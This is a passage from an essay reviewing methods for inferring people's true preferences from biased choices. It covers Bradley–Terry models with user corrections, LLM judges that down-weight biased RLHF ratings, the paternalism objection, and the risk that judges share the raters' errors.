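The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, the second keeps the weights small, and the third adds the person's corrections. After each choice, some participants saw what the method had inferred, such as a liking for emotional films, and could remove the inference or change its strength. Their responses determine $\bar{\theta}$, and μ sets how much $\bar{\theta}$ counts.

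The named dimensions improved predictions of other choices by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films, compared with ten random dimensions. Participants' corrections helped less consistently. Letting people keep or remove inferences added 4.5 points for dilemmas but made no significant difference for films. Letting them adjust the strength of the inferences added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. In every case, participants preferred the summary of their preferences that used their corrections, even where it predicted their choices no better.

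In this method, the list of reasons contains part of the assumption about rationality. An influence that the language model would not offer as a reason, such as alphabetical order, does not become a dimension, so the formula can treat it only as noise. That is sensible in this case, and people can check whether the list leaves out something they care about. But a systematic bias towards one of the listed qualities would still look like a preference. A person who picks serious films to impress other people and never finishes them would seem to love serious films. They could correct this by hand, but doing so would lower the accuracy scores, because accuracy is measured against what people choose.

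People also make errors when they describe their own preferences. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared an AI agent that had seen people's past choices with one that had read their written instructions. Past choices worked better on average, largely because people had difficulty putting their preferences into words. People who showed more biases were harder to predict from both kinds of information, especially from their instructions.

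### The paternalism objection

All of these methods can infer that a person did not want what they chose. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues for AI that supports human flourishing, asks when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for their long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk in their own method, but reply that it reinterprets choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally.

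This is a good reply for the Linda problem, where the mistake is one of logic, but it is weaker for some of the other biases they mention, such as reacting more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Someone who turns down a coin flip that would win them $6 or lose them $5 may simply hate losing money, and no experiment can show that they are wrong to. Horter and colleagues assume that a true preference lies behind the biased one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* disputes this, arguing that people partly construct their preferences and that some of their values cannot be compared on one scale. If so, the judge may have no definite preference to recover.

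Whether a developer may discount a rating also depends on what the rating is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' own judgment, providing evidence about some fact, or having the authority to decide how the system should behave. Designers may correct work done on their behalf, and giving less weight to unreliable evidence is ordinary good practice. But if raters have authority, lowering β gives a person's vote less weight because of an automated assessment of how they cast it.

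However, leaving every rating unchanged can amplify the majority's preference. With β fixed at 1, the ratings favored biased answers three to one, but the trained model gave the less biased answer only 1.8% of the time. Nobody had voted for that outcome, which would affect every user of the model.

The best reply is to show people the inference before acting on it. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) does this in a video-editing tool that infers preferences from users' selections, edits and reversals, then lets them confirm or dismiss each preference before it influences new work. RLHF could do the same by showing raters the suspected error when the judge flags a possible bias, and letting them choose again. This would leave the final choice to the rater, and it could also reverse a mistaken answer, which a low β cannot do. But it takes time, and the judge's explanation could itself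 sway the rater, so developers would probably have to reserve it for important comparisons.

### Hidden assumptions and shared errors

Another objection is that people can inspect an equation but not a language model. The model's own explanations are a poor remedy. When Ying and colleagues asked o3 to justify its answers about people's goals, they found factual mistakes and illogical statements, even where the answers resembled those people gave. It is more reliable to change one fact and check whether the answer changes. If a judge's bias score or a planner's probabilities stay the same when the website preselects a different flight, no explanation can show that the model allows for defaults. Such tests cover only the biases that someone thinks to test, but a hand-written list of biases has the same limitation.

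Readability also has limits as a safeguard. Anyone can read the Bradley–Terry formula, and it still gives the wrong answer to the Linda problem.

A language model may also expect people to be more rational than they are, as GPT-4o did when it reasoned step by step about the gambles in Liu and colleagues' study. This is a serious problem for a planner that relies on the model's probabilities, because exact arithmetic will not correct those probabilities. Researchers could instead fit the probabilities to records of real choices, or take them from a pretrained model, since Binz and colleagues found that pretrained models predict people slightly better than post-trained ones do.

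The objection is weaker against a judge, which is shown the rater's choice and only has to recognise an error in it. In the CogBias experiment, the judge and the model in training were both versions of Mistral-7B. Before training, the model chose the less biased option 42.4% of the time, while the calibrated judge identified the more biased of two answers 82.2% of the time. The tasks are not identical, but the gap suggests that a language model can often recognise a bias it does not avoid. Horter and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because text describing biases is common in training data.

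If the judge shares the raters' errors, it would approve of their mistakes, and the method would pass them on. Horter and colleagues added random noise to the judge's scores and found that, by their measure, correct verdicts did more good than wrong ones did harm even when accuracy fell to 57%. But shared errors systematically favour the same answers that the biased raters favour, so a test with random noise provides little evidence about their effect.

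The danger is probably greatest for questions of preference. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) gave older models standard psychology questions and found that their answers were more human-like on questions about preferences and more rational on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions. Describing a behaviour as a bias does not reliably stop a model from copying it, as Yechiam and Tarabeih found with loss aversion. They warn that scientific papers about biases could become self-fulfilling for language models.

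Agreement between a judge and the raters is therefore weak evidence that both are right, and developers need some examples from another source. Horter and colleagues needed only 20 examples for each bias, but someone had to know which answers were mistakes.
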